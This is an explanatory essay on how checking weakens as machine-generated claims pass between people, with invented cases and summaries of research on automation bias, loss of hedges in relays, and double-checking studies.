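# Verification that decays when people relay machine outputs

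## What counts as a check when work passes through several hands

Most written work in an organisation passes through other people before it reaches its final reader. A nurse copies a dose from a doctor's order, a desk officer condenses a field report for a minister, and a junior lawyer drafts a brief that a partner signs. Verifying a claim means comparing it with the evidence for it, and organisations often give that job to several people in the hope that one will catch what another missed. A relay chain is a sequence of people who each receive a claim or document, may alter it, and pass it on. A link is one person or office in the chain, together with the handover to the next. Verification decays along a chain when people check less the further the work travels, or when they all rely on a check that nobody made.

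Many chains of work now begin with a machine. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. By 2026, 42% of employees in the US technology sector said they used AI daily at work, according to a figure cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026). These employees pass much of what they produce on to other people.

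### One wrong figure and four readers

In an invented example, a consulting firm is preparing a briefing for a heating equipment maker that wants to know how fast the heat pump market is growing. An analyst uploads a dozen documents to a language model, including the national statistics office's annual release, and asks for a four-page draft. The release reports 50,000 installations in one year and 59,000 in the next, a rise of 18%. The draft cites the release but gives the rise as 31%, a number that appears in none of the documents.

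The analyst has the draft and the documents side by side, and she knows a machine wrote the text. She could open the release and find the two totals in a couple of minutes. But she assumes that a model with access to the release copied its figure correctly. She reads the draft through, rewrites a stiff opening paragraph and sends it on with the note "Briefing attached, I've been through it."

The team leader receives a tidy document from a colleague he trusts, with a reference to official statistics beside the figure and no sign that a model was used. He could follow the reference or ask the analyst which page she used, but he takes "I've been through it" to mean that she has checked the numbers. He reads for argument and length, cuts the briefing to two pages and drops the references to save space.

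The department head gets the two pages and a form to sign. She would have to ask where the growth rate came from before she could check it, and she has eleven other documents to release that afternoon. Two people have already worked on this one, so she assumes one of them looked up the numbers. The rate seems high but believable to her, and she signs.

The client receives a finished briefing under the firm's name. The client's staff could look up the official statistics, which are public, but they hired the firm so they would not have to. They copy the 31% into a paper for their board.

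Four people have now read the figure and one has signed off on it, but none has compared it with the release. The comparison would have been easiest for the analyst, who had the release open. With each handover it became harder, and the next reader had less reason to think it necessary.

### Reading, checking and signing

Everyone at the firm could say in good faith that they had checked the briefing, because "check" can mean several different activities. A source check compares a claim with the original evidence for it. Here, that means opening the release and finding 18% where the draft has 31%. Pharmacists use "check" in roughly this strict sense. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* describes a check as examining information and cross-referencing it against the instruction or documentation.

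A plausibility read is reading a document to see whether it looks right, without opening its sources. The team leader did one, and the department head did a quicker one. A reader doing this would notice a rise of 310%, or a figure that contradicted a chart on the next page. But they could not tell whether the correct figure was 31% or 18%, since either would be ordinary for a growing market.

Choudhuri and colleagues found the same distinction when they surveyed 1,534 Microsoft workers about good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. For 630 respondents (63.6%), a sender should at least read and verify the work before handing it over. Reading meant going over the material, while verification meant checking claims against facts, sources and data, or running the code. The researchers counted the two together, so the figure does not show how many respondents would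 have accepted the analyst's read-through alone. However, in a survey summarised in Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees reported having used AI output in their work without evaluating it at all.

An approval is a signature or other sign-off, which may or may not follow a source check. The department head's signature records that she released the briefing, but not whether she opened any sources. This confusion between approving and checking is familiar in hospitals. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), reports that some staff regard a double check as simply a second signature the system requires before work can go ahead.

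Suppose the department head had doubted the 31% and asked a second analyst about it. If she writes "Growth was 31%, can you confirm?", she will get a primed check, one made after another checker has shared their answer or working. To get an independent check, one made without knowing what another checker concluded, she could ask "What growth in installations does the release give?" and hold back the briefing until the analyst replies. ISMP's example of a primed check is a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" Her colleague then knows what she is supposed to find. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

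Checking independently is different from checking against the source. A second analyst who hears "31%" and then opens the release has checked the source and has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch, despite being primed by the figure. Two people who read the briefing in separate rooms have worked independently, but neither has compared it with a source. In a relay chain, nearly every check starts out primed, because anyone who opens the briefing reads "31%" before thinking to look anything up.

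*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that approval did not always involve a real check. The hospital required two registered nurses to sign when giving a medicine, and nurses had come to use primed checking to get both signatures. The researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse defended it by saying that the dose had not changed in three shifts, so they didn't need to repeat the whole procedure. That reasoning is probably right for most doses, but when it is wrong, the chart still shows the same two signatures. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that studies frequently measure whether staff documented a second check, which reveals little about whether they made it independently or with any thought.

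### Why the error looks like the rest of the page

The 31% is a hallucination, meaning content that an AI model states as fact with no basis in any source. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a paper on using language models in finance, traces such figures to the way the models work. A model predicts tokens, which are short pieces of text, so a number that "looks right" may be a few likely tokens rather than the result of a calculation. Where evidence is missing, models tend to fill the gap with plausible content instead of flagging it. Many current systems can run a calculation in code, but the reader of a finished page cannot tell which figures were calculated that way. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, a law review article on AI errors in the professions, Haber adds a harder case, in which a draft leaves out something essential and still looks complete. Checking every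 sentence against its source would not reveal the omission.

The analyst's mistake also has a name, automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, both familiar from aviation and monitoring work. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on incorrect advice that it gives, as the analyst did. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires human overseers to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

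Careless briefings used to be carelessly written too, often enough that a clumsy sentence or a misspelt name could prompt somebody to go back to the documents. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that polish was an imperfect sign of competence because articulate prose took education and editorial labour. Now it takes almost no effort. In the paper's experiment, 81 people without expert knowledge of the topics rated short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). When readers had only the text, fabricated summaries averaged 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference small enough to be chance. One participant described judging by "how the text was worded and flowed".

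That result supports only a modest claim, that lay readers can fail to notice fabrication when the prose is good. The researchers deliberately matched the fabrications to the true summaries in length and tone, which removed obvious slips. In the text-only condition, the true summary was about quantum computing while the false ones were about silk and matcha tea, so the difference in subject may explain part of the scores.

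In April 2023, the job platform Freelancer.com gave some of its users a tool that writes a cover letter tailored to a job post with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. A well-tailored letter had been a useful sign of a good applicant, but Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch. It fell even for letters that applicants wrote without the tool. Employers gave more weight to work histories, which are harder to fake. Tailoring lost the most value as a signal among experienced employers, perhaps because they knew the pool of applicants well enough to notice the change. A team leader who receives a single briefing from a trusted colleague has no such pool to compare it with.

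In the Microsoft survey, 76 respondents treated stock AI phrasing and formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the work. Such signs cast doubt on a whole document without showing which number is wrong, and they are easy to remove. Another 59 respondents wanted senders to put AI-supported work back into their own voice. The analyst in the example did this when she rewrote the stiff opening, which removed the team leader's best hint.

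### When later readers do not know about the machine

Most accounts of automation bias concern one person using one machine. Of the four readers here, only the analyst fits that description. The team leader trusts the analyst, the department head trusts the team, and the client trusts the firm. A warning about the weaknesses of AI might have helped the analyst, but it would have done little for the later readers, who did not know it applied to the page they were reading.

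It is hard to know how often people pass on AI-generated work without saying so, because the evidence is self-reported. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of 2,037 working US adults for the software company WalkMe, in which 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. In the Melbourne Business School survey, more than half did. Neither figure measures the share of documents passed on without a label, but both are too high for a reader to assume that a colleague would have mentioned using AI.

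People have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. Writers fear that disclosure will make their work seem less original and less credible, according to research reviewed in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), and readers do rate text lower when it is labeled as AI. For the freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), AI use had become so common that raising it with a client often felt unnecessary or awkward. Those who did raise it tended to describe the AI in general terms as a helper and assure clients that humans still checked accuracy. That assurance does not tell a client which figures anyone checked.

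People later in the chain have to infer how the work was done. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) notes that workplaces commonly assume that if a deliverable is adequate, someone has adequately done the work behind it. This was a fairly safe inference with a human author, since a person could hardly write four pages on heat pumps without reading something about them. A model can produce those pages without anyone at the firm having read the source material. Haber argues that errors then gain authority as they are passed on, because each institution that reuses them applies procedures designed for human authors. He offers this as a theory and concedes that undetected cases, which would be the best evidence for it, are inherently hard to find.

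Adding more people to the chain does not necessarily restore the verification that was lost. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service guidance lists "presuming someone else will catch the mistake" among the hazards of a second check. This is related to social loafing, the drop in effort when people share responsibility for a task. Several checks that rely on one another provide less assurance than the same number of independent checks.

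### Three questions to ask of any case

The same three questions apply to a hospital ward, an intelligence service or a court.

An account of how relayed work was checked has to name who opened the source and which document they opened. "The team reviewed it" could mean only that four people read the work and found it plausible. In the briefing case, four people had the chance to open the source, but nobody did.

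The department head approved the work without checking it, and hers is the only name on the form, so an investigator who began with the paperwork would find a signature in place of a check.

The analyst's "I've been through it" was true of her reading, but the team leader took it to cover the figures. In the Microsoft survey, 48 respondents asked senders to state which sources and claims they had checked and what remained open. That is only 4.8%, but they raised the point unprompted, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many others would agree. A general warning is a poor substitute. Fourteen respondents objected to notes asking the recipient to "please verify", which hand over the work without indicating where to look. The analyst could have said in ten words, "I read it through but did not check the figures", which would have given the team leader a reason to open the release.

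## What a claim loses each time it is passed on

Even if the analyst had told the team leader that she had not checked the figures in the heat pump briefing, her warning would have reached the department head only if the team leader had copied it into his own message.

A warning like this is reliability information, which is anything in a message that helps the receiver judge how far to trust it. Hedges such as "probably", named sources, known error rates and remarks about missing data all count. People can leave all of this out and still feel that they have passed the claim on. Researchers have measured how much is lost by setting up small chains of people or language models that relay claims.

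### One sentence through four relays

In an invented example, a health authority asks a language model to summarise the quarterly returns from its nine clinics. The model's one sentence about waiting times is accurate, and four people then pass it on.

| Link | Wording | What this link left out |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, in a summary | "Provisional returns from seven of the nine clinics suggest that waiting times fell by about 12% from January to March; the two largest clinics have not reported." | |
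| Data officer, in an email | "Provisional returns from seven clinics suggest that waiting times fell by about 12% from January to March." | Two clinics are missing, and they are the largest |
| Service manager, in a weekly note | "Provisional figures suggest that waiting times fell by about 12% last quarter." | The figures are returns from seven clinics |
| Assistant, on a slide for the board | "Waiting times down 12% last quarter" | "Provisional", "suggest" and "about" |
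| Press officer, in a statement | "Our clinics have cut waiting times by 12%." | The period |

Any of these edits would pass as ordinary tidying, and none changes the 12% figure. But the final statement covers all nine clinics. If the two largest treat 60% of the patients, and waiting times there rose from 50 days to 53 while those at the other seven fell from 50 to 44, the average across all patients would have fallen by only about 1%.

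Someone reading the data officer's email can ask which seven clinics reported and how many clinics there are in total. A reader of the weekly note can ask when the final figures are due. Nothing on the slide would prompt a question. A journalist who doubts the press statement has to find out that the number came from clinic returns before she can ask for them. If she rings the press officer, he will look at the slide and find the same 12%.

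Nobody invented anything in this case, whereas the 31% in the heat pump briefing was invented. A source check would have correctly passed the model's sentence, but it would not have covered the press statement, because that makes a different claim.

### Forecasts by voice message

The clinic example was built so that the sentence keeps its number and loses its qualifications. Graeber, Noy and Roth tested whether people do this when they pass on information, in experiments reported first in *Lost in Transmission* (2024) and then in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (2025). In November 2023 they recruited 540 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person heard two forecasts of about a minute each, one about house prices in an unnamed city and one about the revenue of an unnamed retailer, and then recorded a voice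 message passing on each.

One in ten of the people relaying the forecast could win $20. Their chance of winning was higher the closer their message came to shifting listeners' expectations as much as the original did. They therefore had a financial reason to keep anything that would affect how much a listener believed the forecast.

The researchers varied the claim and its reliability separately. Half the forecasts predicted a rise and half a fall. In some recordings, the speaker used words like "definitely" and professed high confidence. In others, the speaker read the same text with words like "possibly" and professed no confidence. In another set, the researchers also varied the speaker's fluency, credentials and sources.

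Another 1,510 people then heard either an original or a relayed message, and knew which kind they were hearing. They estimated what the original speaker had predicted and how likely that prediction was to be roughly right. The loss in relaying is the share of the difference between two versions that listeners no longer notice:

loss = (gap after originals − gap after relays) ÷ gap after originals

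Listeners who heard an original speaker predict a rise and those who heard one predict a fall gave estimates 1.37 standard deviations apart (a measure scaled to the spread of answers). After a relay, that gap was 0.88, a loss of roughly 35%. The gap in perceived reliability between confident and shaky speakers shrank from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss of about 90%.

The message transcripts fit these numbers. Two human coders and a language model found the prediction in 87% to 95% of them, but found any sign of its reliability in only 30% to 45%, even though a single "might" counted. Lack of room does not explain the difference, because some relays spoke for 200 to 300 words, longer than the originals, and all the coders agreed on a sign of reliability in only about a fifth of those messages. These relays used the extra words mostly for the forecaster's arguments. Much of the extra loss came from messages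 that kept one sign of reliability and dropped several others.

People who heard the original forecasts changed their own expectations about twice as much after a confident forecast as after a shaky one. When the forecasts were relayed, listeners changed their expectations by about the same amount for both. They knew the message was second-hand, but on average they did not rate the forecasts as less reliable for it. Shaky forecasts gained credibility, while confident ones lost it and kept only about half their original influence. Relaying therefore helps weak claims get through and also reduces the influence of people who did the work properly and said so.

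A further experiment, with 181 relays and 834 listeners, tested whether reliability is lost because adverbs are easy to drop. The speakers ended with figures instead, such as a fall of about 8% and a confidence of either 10% or more than 90%. About 45% of relays passed on the forecast figure and 25% passed on the confidence figure. The loss of the claim dropped to about 13%, but the loss of reliability stayed at 89%. Writing "10% confident" instead of "possibly" therefore seems to do little for a listener one step away.

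All of these losses happened in a single handover. The design does not show what a second or third would do, but little information about reliability remained after the first.

### People remember the warning and leave it out

When asked, the relays rated passing on reliability as almost as useful for winning the bonus as passing on the claim (68% against 71%), so they probably didn't leave it out because they thought it was unimportant. Graeber and colleagues also ran a version that explicitly paid people equally for both, and the relays still lost 65% of the reliability information, against 40% of the claim.

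People who relay a claim seem able to remember how reliable the original speaker was and put it into words, even when they leave it out. When 97 people could choose whether to be paid for passing on the claim or the speaker's reliability, 62% chose reliability, and virtually all of those passed it on. Minutes after recording their messages, relays could also describe the speaker's reliability about as well as people who had just heard the recording.

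The remaining explanation is that people don't think about how reliable a claim is while they are retelling it. Psychologists distinguish cued recall, in which a prompt points to the item, from free recall, in which a person produces whatever comes to mind. Retelling relies mostly on free recall, which brings back the story but not its reliability.

To test this, the researchers kept the explicit payment and added prompts. The 244 relays answered extra questions about their task, had to tick both "level" and "reliability" before each recording, and saw a reminder in large red letters while they spoke. Nearly 80% of their messages now mentioned reliability, and the loss of reliability information fell from 65% to 39%. But the loss of the claim rose from 40% to about 53%, possibly because the added talk about confidence left less room for the forecast. If an organisation makes its staff state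 their confidence, they may describe the finding less well.

The trade-off may still be worthwhile for verification, because a checker with little time mostly needs to know which claims are weak. Listeners to the prompted relays recognised unreliable forecasts, just as listeners to the originals did, and the remaining loss affected only the reliable forecasts. However, the experiment used all its prompts together, so it gives no evidence that a line of red text alone would be enough.

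People seldom ask one another how certain a claim is. Graeber and colleagues had a language model classify the questions in a large collection of recorded British conversations. It found about 71,000 questions, of which 102 explicitly asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Nearly 20,000 of the questions concerned things the other person could know only at second hand, and two of those asked about certainty or reliability. These were mostly chats at home, and colleagues preparing a document for signature may well ask more often. The collection also suggests why warnings are hard to recall. Phrases like "maybe" and "I'm quite sure" are about 40% more similar in meaning to one another than claims are, so a speaker may struggle to remember which phrase went with which claim.

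The researchers collected data for a follow-up in December 2025, planning for 200 relays and 800 listeners. According to its analysis plan, *Robustness study with belief distributions*, the follow-up repeats the main design but asks listeners to spread probabilities over a range of outcomes instead of giving one best guess. The trial's registry entry (2026), last updated on 17 January, marks it as completed and lists no results. The abstract of the paper's latest version, *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information* (2026), puts the loss of reliability at more than twice the loss of the claim across payment schemes. The August 2025 revision gives "about three times" for the main experiment alone. The newer abstract adds that the loss makes listeners' later decisions substantially less efficient.

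### Shortening a medical abstract five times

Written relays may lose less than relays from memory because the person can reread the source, as the team leader in the heat pump case could. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) describes an experiment in which crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, shortened 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in stages. The first worker cut an abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000. The next saw only that summary and cut it to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and finally 64 characters, roughly the length of an email subject line. Each abstract went through eight such chains.

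Shortening a text loses detail even when nobody relays it. The researchers therefore had other workers summarise the original abstract directly to each length. The difference between these summaries and chained ones of the same length measures the damage done by relaying. Annotators then judged whether each fact from the abstract was fully present, partly present, missing or contradicted.

Relaying did the most damage to the study's conclusion. Chained summaries represented it correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. Among the facts that survived intact at 64 characters, conclusions made up 4% in the chained summaries and 13% in the direct ones, while facts about the participants made up 29% and 14%.

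This seems to conflict with the voice messages, in which the claim survived fairly well. The forecasts made a simple claim, up or down, which the speaker repeated at the end, whereas medical conclusions often include a qualification. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but that the association reversed after the researchers accounted for smoking and other differences. In one chain, the wording grew vaguer at each step until the final summary contradicted the study. The reversal was the study's finding, so anyone who dropped it as a detail changed the conclusion.

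Key terms survived more often than the facts they came from. A term that had survived several steps became more likely to survive the next one, while facts became less likely to. A late summary can therefore use the right vocabulary but give the wrong result, and reading it for plausibility is a poor way to catch the error.

The workers also took a quiz on each topic. High scorers lost significantly fewer facts than low scorers when they summarised the original abstract, but in the chains the difference was not significant. Expertise appears to help people who have the source, and to help much less when they have only a colleague's summary. Many organisations put their most senior reader at the end of the chain, where this evidence suggests that knowing the subject helps least.

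Relayed summaries preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as direct summaries did when they were written from the best version at the previous step. A clear 500-character text is easier to condense than an abstract full of jargon. The exception was the study's main conclusion, which the relayed summaries preserved less well. The researchers also picked out the best versions afterwards by counting facts, which nobody in a working chain could do without the abstract. Summaries that kept more of the original key terms lost less in later steps, which is a modest argument for copying a source's wording rather than improving it.

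The task was harder than most office work because the workers were not medical specialists, could not copy and paste, and had to halve the text every time. An office worker can usually attach the original document to a summary, so readers who open the document lose nothing.

### A hundred machine relays

Software now does some of the relaying as well. One model condenses a report, and another turns the summary into an email for a person to read. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built chains of 100 relays from a single Google model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran each chain 100 times. Each relay received only the previous text and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent.

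One source text was an invented 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 items in it, including names, dates, sums of money, percentages, quotations and hedges. On average, 8.8 items survived, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss came within the first 20 relays, after which the text barely changed. The name of the city survived in every chain. Hedges and officials' arguments for and against the plan had a half-life of one relay. Quotations and percentages lasted one to three relays.

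At the end of each chain, the researchers asked the model to write up the information for a human reader, and the count moved from 8.7 items to 8.8. A model at the end of a chain can make the text smoother, but it has no access to what earlier relays removed.

A hundred relays is far more than a document goes through in any ordinary office, but this matters less because the items a checker would most want disappeared in the first few. The thin evidence on hedges is a bigger weakness. The article contained only two, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns", and the instruction to pass on the important parts encouraged cutting. A model told to preserve every qualification might do much better.

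A second text gave three views on how organisations should handle personal data, introducing each as one that some people hold. After 100 relays, fewer than one of the three views remained on average, and the model had often turned the disagreement into a framework with numbered parts. A reader of that version would not learn that anyone disagreed or whom to ask about it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited people to read either the original texts or the versions produced after 100 relays. Readers found the relayed versions more credible and more polished, but recalled fewer facts and perceived less balance. The poorer recall is unsurprising, since readers can't learn facts that the text no longer contains. The higher credibility is more worrying, because the relays had removed quotations, percentages and attributions, which readers would need to check the text.

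People were only the final readers in these chains, whereas they did all the relaying in the voice-message and abstract experiments. A machine wrote the heat pump briefing and people relayed it at every later link, so neither set of numbers applies to it directly.

### Toward the middle, and sometimes toward certainty

In experiments, tentative claims became more assertive as they were relayed, while confident claims became less so. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from "speculative" to "biological certainty". On a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, these started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, all ten had moved to around 4.4, and the gap between the most and least assertive had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. The most hedged versions had gained up to 1.8 points and the most assertive had lost up to 2.6.

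The people who listened to voice messages showed a similar pattern, with shaky forecasts gaining credibility and solid ones losing it. The department head with eleven other documents to release could sensibly open the sources for only the two or three weakest claims, but those claims are harder to pick out after a relay or two because they sound much like the strong ones.

The clinic sentence ended up saying "have cut", which expresses much more than moderate confidence. An AI relay with a neutral instruction might have stopped at "waiting times fell by about 12%", but the press officer had a reason to go further. Graeber and colleagues paid their participants to be faithful, and Gemini had no stake in how Riverside's libraries turned out. People at work often want a claim to be strong, like those behind a police report that inflated Dutch accounts, so the experiments probably understate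 the problem in this respect.

The experiments may overstate the loss in other respects. Unlike colleagues, the participants were strangers who could not call the speaker, ask a question or decline to pass on something they doubted. Evidence from ordinary life is mostly anecdotal. For example, Graeber and colleagues recall the "4% rule" for spending retirement savings, which began as a descriptive finding in a 1994 paper. Its author had warned that his data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from, and he later expressed surprise at how quickly people dropped the caveats.

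Colleagues can also send the earlier text along with their own, and some organisations use records that keep the evidence attached to a claim. How much this helps depends on how far back the attachment goes. If the assistant had attached the service manager's note to the slide, the board would have seen that the figures were provisional. The data officer's email would have shown them that seven clinics had reported. They would have needed the model's original sentence or the returns to learn that the two largest clinics had not reported.

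## Why people check less when someone else is checking too

Attaching the source to a claim makes a check possible, but someone still has to read the source. The department head in the heat pump case might not have looked at the statistics office's release even if the team leader had attached it to the briefing, because she assumed that one of two colleagues had already looked up the numbers. Psychologists have studied how such a belief affects checking by giving people the same inspection task to do alone, with a partner, or after a machine has done it.

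### Effort, responsibility and trust in machines

Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. In the classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled a rope less hard in groups. Cymek (2024) writes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, or when several people duplicate the same work. A double check meets the last condition because it has a second person repeat the first person's work.

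*Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* describes diffusion of responsibility as accountability spreading across a group until each member feels less responsible for the outcome. Saying "It was a team decision" can be a sign of it, although someone does take responsibility for many team decisions. Diffusion of responsibility and careless checking often occur together, but a person can feel fully responsible for a document and still read it carelessly.

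The analyst's mistake was automation bias, which can occur without a second person. It is harder to distinguish from social loafing when people treat a machine as a teammate. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to think them through.

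### Pairs watching an automated plant

Much of the experimental evidence comes from the Technische Universität Berlin, where Cymek, Dietrich Manzey and others built a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. Participants ordered supplies, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system at the same time. The system might report that a reaction chamber was too hot and propose cooling it. To verify the report, a participant had to click two buttons that revealed the raw readings. The software counted these source checks.

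Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), gave 36 people 144 such diagnoses each over about 48 minutes. Some worked alone. Others were told that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count. People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while those in pairs checked 85 each. Together, the two members of a pair covered an average of 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. If both had checked as often as the solo workers and chosen their diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 137. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the second person.

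The automation never failed there, so the experiment measured checks but not missed errors. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) counted both checks and the failures people found. It compared people working alone with pairs who expected only a team evaluation and pairs who expected individual feedback afterwards. People in the team-evaluation pairs each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. People who expected individual feedback did about as well as those working alone, and two of them together did better. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already reported a similar pattern among 46 people.

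The feedback was due only after the task, so expecting it was enough to restore the effort. The department head's signature identifies her, but it would have the same effect only if she expected somebody to review how well she had checked.

### Seeing the first checker's verdict

The partners in the plant worked at the same time, but people in a relay chain work one after another, and the later ones usually see what the earlier ones decided. Cymek and Manzey tested sequential checking in *Sequential human redundancy* (2022). Participants checked the quality of chemicals, again alongside other tasks. The second checker saw the first checker's verdicts in only one of the two experiments.

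Second checkers who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner cut their checking substantially and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. Second checkers who didn't see their partner's verdicts kept up their effort, as did first checkers in both experiments. According to Cymek's later account, those who cut back did not put the saved effort into the parallel task that only they were doing. They seem to have worked less overall, which suggests they weren't sensibly moving their attention to where it was needed.

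Even with visible verdicts, two checkers together found more defects than one, because only the second checker cut back. The pair still had one full check and part of another. In the 2018 experiment, pairs without individual feedback gained nothing, probably because both members had cut back.

In her 2024 paper, Cymek removed the competing tasks. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter E, using the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time. In the blind version, with 60 people, neither first nor second checkers showed any sign of loafing. In the other version, with 57 people, second checkers saw scripted marks presented as a partner's. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first checkers and 7.6 for people working alone.

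Only the difference between first and second checkers was statistically significant. Part of it may have come from first checkers trying harder because a partner would see their marks. In the last quarter of the images, the scripted partner marked nothing, and second checkers found 3.1 of the nine targets, almost the same as the 3.2 found by people working alone. The large loss from 2022 did not recur. Cymek suggests the lighter workload may explain this, but with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. The department head had eleven other documents to release, a workload closer to that of the busy participants in 2022.

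McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This result may not hold in every job. In *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), independent double checks helped experienced nurses but not early-career ones.

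### Inspecting boards after a robot

The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to find cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The researchers had scripted the marks to be perfect for the first three quarters of the session and then to omit five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

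Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suggest that the students with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Opening a source is likewise only part of checking it, so a manager who counted opened files or minutes spent would miss this kind of difference.

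The result needs replication. Its reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test of the same statistic gives about 0.07. The two groups also had different experiences before the robot's first miss. Students working alone had been finding defects all along, while the others had gone through 240 boards without seeing a defect the robot hadn't marked. People often overlook things that rarely turn up, so the second group may have missed more defects just because they had stopped expecting to find any.

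### Sharing responsibility with a machine

The students who worked after the robot and those who worked alone both said they felt responsible for the task. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* that people may even take on more responsibility when their teammate is a machine. They asked participants to imagine being on a two-member bank team whose loan decisions had gone wrong for unclear reasons. In the first of four studies, 302 participants gave themselves 48 out of 100 points of responsibility if their teammate was an AI system and 41 if it was a person. Participants showed the same tendency in the other three studies, apparently because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act.

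Results differ when the machine takes over more of the decision. In the legal scenarios of *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale as the AI's role grew. The human also had less authority in the scenarios with more AI, so the fall is unsurprising. Both sets of experiments measure how people assign blame in imagined cases, which may have little to do with how carefully they check.

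In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 licensed physicians diagnose ten written cases, see advice from ChatGPT, and revise their answers if they wished. A control group, which received no special statement about responsibility, got 59% of the diagnoses right. Physicians who read that responsibility was shared equally got 50%. That drop could be chance (p = 0.07), but their confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 60%. Those who were reminded of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed did best, at 72%.

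This pattern fits diffusion of responsibility, but Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The pattern suggests that a general statement of who is accountable is less effective than a prompt when a check is needed. Such a prompt could not have helped with the heat pump briefing, because nobody had worked out their own growth rate to compare with the model's.

### Checking an AI's figures against a table

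A much larger experiment had people check a machine's claims without a partner, so it tested automation bias more than loafing. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", such as a company's emissions in one category for 2020, and participants had to mark it correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote these claims themselves, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made in the same task. The table was on the same screen as the claim, so checking it took little more than a glance.

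People caught 82% of wrong-digit errors and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the written rules on which emissions count. A checker who has the source open can still approve a wrong figure if they don't understand what the source is reporting.

Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a claim. They rejected fewer claims, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse judges on average. That reluctance still matters in a relay chain, where an unnecessary objection may waste a few minutes but a missed error goes on to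 the next reader. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the claims and another correct them, which would spare the judges the extra work but add another handover.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a short survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables. The experiment also had no group working without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused.

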